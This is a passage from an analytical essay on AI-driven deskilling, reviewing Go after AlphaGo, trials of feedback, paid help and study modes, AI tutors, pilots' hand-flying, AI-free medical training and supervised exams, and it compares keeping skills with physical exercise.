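Lee's despair shows that a better machine can destroy the value of a skill for the person who has it. On Hurka's theory, a win over another professional is still as difficult, and as much of an achievement, as it was in 2015. That was evidently little comfort to Lee, who had wanted to be better at Go than anyone or anything else.

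Few people are in that position. A club player has always known that thousands of people could beat them, so one more opponent, even an unbeatable one, changes very little. The same is true of nearly everyone who writes, since they were never going to be the best writer in the world and cannot lose that status to a machine.

Lee also reacted differently at first. Shin and colleagues quote him as saying that AlphaGo "made me realize that I must study Go more". Hundreds of other professionals kept playing and improved. Lee is the most famous case of someone giving up because of AI, but one case cannot show how many others felt the same.

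### How far games resemble work and school

Chess and Go have survived under conditions that most work does not share. People choose to play them, and the games rank people against each other, so beating a rival still counts even if a phone could beat both players. The rules also ban computer help during play. Without that ban, a tournament would soon measure little except who had the better program.

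Chess professionals can earn a living because people enjoy watching them play. Translators and writers don't have this protection, because nobody would pay to watch them work. A client wants a good translation and has no reason to care whether a person produced it, and other translators will use AI if it makes them faster. The fall in freelance writers' earnings after ChatGPT is therefore a much better guide to how AI affects working writers than the history of chess.

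Some writing and speaking resembles a game. Debating competitions and supervised exams rank people and can ban AI. Poets and diarists write by choice, and most don't need to earn money from it. People will probably keep doing these things as long as they enjoy them, much as they have kept playing chess.

Schools are a harder case because pupils have to attend. The value of a pursuit can be a good reason to take it up without being a good reason to make everyone do it. Playing the cello is worthwhile, but no country makes all its children practise it for ten years. Compulsion may even defeat the purpose if Suits is right that players must accept the obstacles willingly.

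MacIntyre's child is the best argument for some compulsion, since the child would never have discovered what chess has to offer without a push. But that justifies only an introduction, such as many schools give in music and painting, after which pupils can choose whether to continue. Ferdman's argument justifies more compulsion, because everyone needs to be able to reason and to persist at difficult things. But a school could develop those capacities through mathematics, carpentry or running a small business, so it would need a reason to choose essays. The classroom experiments found that writing modestly helps pupils learn other subjects, which is a better reason than the pleasure some pupils will eventually take in writing well.

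## Trials of ways to keep skills while using AI

People who use AI every day still need practice to keep a skill. A company can design the tool so that people still do some of the work, a school or employer can set aside time without AI, or people can choose when to work without it. Researchers have mostly tested the design of the tool, usually on people learning something new over minutes or weeks. There is much less evidence on AI-free sessions, and the evidence on personal choice suggests that many people won't practise if it's left up to them.

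### Telling people how they use AI

Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tried to discourage people from taking answers without blocking them. In August 2026, 704 adults in the UK practised ten fraction problems online, then did six more without help. One group practised alone. The other four had an AI assistant that offered guidance and gave the full answer only if asked. Two things varied between those four groups:

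- **Feedback.** After each problem, some people read a short message about how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to watch for next.
- **Reward.** Some people earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had asked for guidance at most, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. The points were not worth any money.

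| Group | People | Practice problems where they asked for the full answer | Score on the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| AI with reward | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 139 | 10% | 64% |

The feedback seems to have helped. With it, the odds of a correct answer on the test (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) were 1.51 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to 60%. The odds of asking for the full answer were 0.47 times as high.

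Both estimates are uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.98 to 2.33 and 0.22 to 1.00, where 1 means no effect. Maier and colleagues had predicted both effects and used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. On the more common two-sided test, both results would narrowly miss significance.

The feedback also had little harm to prevent. People who used AI without feedback scored only 3 points lower than people who practised without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Feedback only brought people back to roughly the level of those who had practised without AI. The assistant's design may explain the small gap, since fewer than 40% of the group without feedback ever asked it for a full answer. In the earlier fractions experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers.

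With feedback, about as many people took at least one answer as without it. But after taking one, people who got feedback took the next one 56% of the time, compared with 70% for those who didn't, so the messages may have interrupted a habit. The effect might not last, because people could easily learn to ignore the messages, as they do cookie notices.

The reward did not reliably improve test scores or reduce how often people took answers from the assistant. It made people use the assistant less overall, even though they lost no points for asking for guidance, so some may have missed useful hints.

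### Charging for help

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which help cost participants a small amount of real money. Participants solved puzzles by putting six objects in order using five clues. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again. The "AI" was a simulation that revealed the correct position of one object at a time. Solving a puzzle earned 1 point, worth 15 cents during the middle phase, and each request for help cost either 0.1 or 0.18 points (1.5 or 2.7 cents).

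The analysis covered 124 American graduates. Those who paid the lower price made 6.67 requests on average, against 3.33 at the higher price. Wu and colleagues measured skill as correctly placed objects per minute, and everyone got faster with practice:

| Group | People | Improvement from first phase to last |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42 | 1.95 |
| Expensive help | 39 | 1.66 |
| Cheap help | 43 | 1.32 |

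This order fits the idea that easy help gets in the way of learning, but the evidence is weak. Both the difference in requests and the difference in improvement between cheap help and no AI reached only p < 0.10 on a one-sided test. If neither price nor AI made any difference, chance would still produce a result at least that strong in the predicted direction up to one time in ten. The groups were equally accurate in the last phase, but the cheap-help group was slower, taking 112 seconds a puzzle compared with 92 for people who had no AI.

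People who worked longer before asking for help improved slightly more, but how often they asked did not predict how much they improved. This suggests that trying first helps, though the people who waited longest may have improved more because they were keener to learn.

Charging people points or small amounts of money for help seems to make them ask for less of it, but neither trial showed convincingly that they learn more as a result.

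### Study modes

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer learning modes that guide students with questions and explanations, much like the guided tutor in the Turkish school. OpenAI and Google have published encouraging trials of their learning modes, but neither trial included a comparison with an ordinary chatbot.

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) gives early results for more than 300 college students preparing for two exams. Some had access to ChatGPT's study mode, and the others used Google Search and YouTube with AI summaries turned off. Students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. Neuroscience scores did not clearly differ, though technical problems had shortened some students' study time.

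Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers a larger and longer trial, with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half of the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning mode in about half of their lessons. Pupils worked in pairs, and the teacher set the goals and led a discussion afterwards. Scores in these classes rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other classes, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or very large.

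Pupils also seemed to get better at using the tool. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that requests for solutions fell from 25% of their questions in the first week to 10% in the last. But pupils who were already good at mathematics gained the most, and the trial cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the lessons teachers built around it.

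An ordinary chatbot may sometimes work as well. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT or any other AI. Those students scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the rest on a test taken without AI straight afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) ahead, and they wrote better essays without help.

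This is an exception to the pattern in the earlier experiments. One likely reason is that both groups spent the same amount of time learning. Students with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching, but at home many would have finished early and stopped. Another likely reason is that the students mostly used the chatbot to explain things. The gain in test scores faded among those who had AI write for them, but they were only 9% of the AI users, or about seven people. The second essay was also on the same topic as the first, so it may have been better only because students knew more about gene editing.

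### Tutors that students avoid

A tutor that withholds answers helps only if students use it. Common Sense Media's *Parents' Ultimate Guide to ChatGPT Study Mode* notes that students have to choose study mode and can still use regular ChatGPT. In Sierra Leone, 69% of pupils in the Gemini classes reached the target of 12 hours, but their teachers had put Gemini in the timetable. Google and Fab AI say that voluntary use of new educational tools is usually around 5%.

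Even students who like a tool may not go back to it. In *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics* (2026), students found an AI learning aid easy to use, but few chose it later for a graded homework problem. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) found that students treated guidance as an obstacle to getting answers and asked for answers more often when an assessment was due.

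Making an AI tutor stricter can backfire. *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026) reports a trial in which 132 programming students each used one of four AI assistants. Students gave the lowest ratings to the one that had the most information about their work but replied with guiding questions. Such an assistant may teach well, but frustrated students can switch to a general chatbot.

In the worst case, students with an AI tutor do less of their other coursework. Liu, Sweet and colleagues ran a trial with 2,379 undergraduates at a large American university, reported in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and activity on the course website by 0.90. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29, which was short of the usual threshold for statistical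 significance. First-generation college students seemed to lose more. Perhaps students skipped the readings and exercises because they expected the tutor to help when they needed it.

Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, contrasts this with a more promising study of AI mathematics practice for struggling middle-school pupils. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also found a benefit. Its tools included a tutor that let students lead and withheld final answers, and a programming partner that explained errors but would not write graded code. Tools may work better when the course instructor designs them, but the trials differ in too many other ways to be sure.

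### Pilots and hand-flying

If people avoid a tool that makes them work, an employer or regulator can require them to do some work without any tool. Aviation is the usual model. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a nonbinding safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand at suitable times, such as when the workload is low. Since 2019 the FAA has required airlines to train pilots in a simulator to fly by hand with unreliable airspeed readings, a fault that nearly all of the pilots Casner tested had trouble handling.

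Nobody seems to have measured what the advice achieved. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether pilots changed their habits or flew better as a result. The best indirect evidence is that pilots who had made more landings recently flew more precisely, which suggests that practice would help if airlines allowed enough of it.

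### AI-free sessions in medicine

Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, want surgical training to copy aviation. They propose regular "AI-off" assessments, and case conferences in which trainees reach their own diagnosis and treatment plan before seeing the AI's. Trainees would then have to explain what the AI added and where it might be wrong.

The proposal is sensible but untested. The editorial that makes it reports no trial of whether such sessions preserve judgment. Hospitals could find out by starting the sessions in some training programmes a year before others and testing all the trainees without AI at the end of that year.

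If AI helps doctors find more tumours, practising without it on real patients may harm those patients. For scans, the doctor can write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so the patient benefits from both. This takes longer, but it is safer than switching the AI off for the day. For a live procedure such as a colonoscopy, the obvious alternative is for doctors to practise on old recordings and simulators.

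### Supervised and oral exams

Exams are the easiest way for schools and universities to create AI-free time, and some already use them for this. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that sales of blue books, the booklets American students use for handwritten exams, had risen 80% over two academic years at the University of California, Berkeley. Oral exams are another option, because a student who cannot explain their own essay probably did not do the thinking behind it. However, examining 200 students for twenty minutes each takes about 67 hours of staff time.

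These exams show what students can do alone, but they may not make students practise. Regular exams without AI did not stop most users of the plain chatbot in Turkey from asking it for answers. A final exam that decides a student's degree may give them a stronger reason to practise, especially if they fail a mock exam first and have time to change their habits. Testing this would require a trial that compares similar courses with and without such exams, and there does not seem to be one.

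A timed exam is also a poor test of some kinds of writing. It rewards people who can produce a decent argument in an hour, but much of the skill of writing is in rereading a draft later and noticing that the argument doesn't work. Schools that want to preserve this skill would need supervised sessions in which pupils return to their own drafts.

### The comparison with exercise

Paul Graham expects practice to become optional. He points out that preindustrial work made most people strong, but now people who want to be strong have to work out. He thinks the same will happen with writing, and that the only smart people will be "those who choose to be."

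Exercise is a useful comparison because there are figures on how many people choose to do it. The World Health Organization estimates that in 2022, 31% of adults, about 1.8 billion people, did not meet its modest standard of 150 minutes of moderate activity a week or the equivalent. That was up from about 26% in 2010.

That leaves more than two-thirds of adults active enough, but the estimate counts physical jobs, housework and walking to work, so it overstates how many people exercise by choice. Graham's own example is strength, and fewer people meet guidelines that include it. According to the US National Center for Health Statistics, only 24% of American adults met the guidelines for both aerobic and muscle-strengthening activity in 2020. People with higher incomes were at least twice as likely to meet both as people in poverty.

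If writing and reasoning followed the same pattern, most people would practise too little, and those with the least money and free time would practise least. Some of the trials suggest a similar pattern. In the fractions trial with feedback, people who felt less confident or liked hard thinking less took more answers. Knowing about the risk may not be enough to make people practise. FutureEd describes a survey by the research organisation RAND in which students worried that AI was weakening their critical thinking, even as more of them reported using it for schoolwork. It also quotes the researcher Rismanchian, who argues that students have to value learning enough to resist handing it over to AI.

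Ordinary conversation gives mental skills some exercise, but people are less likely to notice a lack of mental exercise than a lack of physical exercise. The students who learned less with a chatbot did not notice, whereas someone who is out of shape notices when climbing stairs.

Most people today could not do a medieval farmworker's job, and few of them mind, because they would rather have a tractor. But losing the exercise that came with the work does harm them, since inactivity causes heart disease and diabetes. The comparison therefore supports Graham only if writing is more like exercise than like carrying sacks. That depends on his claim that some thinking can only be done in writing, which the experiments on writing do not establish.

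### Who pays, and for which skills

Practicing without AI does the least harm at school, because nobody needs the result, as somebody usually does at work. A fourteen-year-old's essay on the French Revolution can take longer to write and be worse than AI's without doing any harm.

Suppose AI makes a programmer five times as fast, and they spend 4 hours of a 40-hour week coding without it. If they write one unit of code an hour by hand, they produce 184 units that week instead of the 200 they would produce with AI all week, a loss of 8%. If AI made them a hundred times as fast, the loss would be 9.9%. The loss grows as AI gets faster, but it can never exceed 10%, the share of the week spent coding without AI.

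Many employers would balk at even 8%, particularly when a rival can hire the worker afterwards. If workers have to practise in their own time, those with young children or second jobs will do less of it, as happens with exercise. A licensing body can avoid both problems by requiring everyone in a profession to practise during working hours, so no firm gains by skipping it. Customers then pay slightly higher prices, which are easy to justify for surgeons and pilots, whose mistakes can kill people who had no say, but hard to justify for people who write product descriptions.

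Nobody has time to keep up every skill. The skills most worth practicing regularly are those people would need in an emergency, with no time to relearn them, and those they use to find AI's mistakes. Adults can safely let many of the others go, but children need a broader range of practice because they are learning these skills for the first time.
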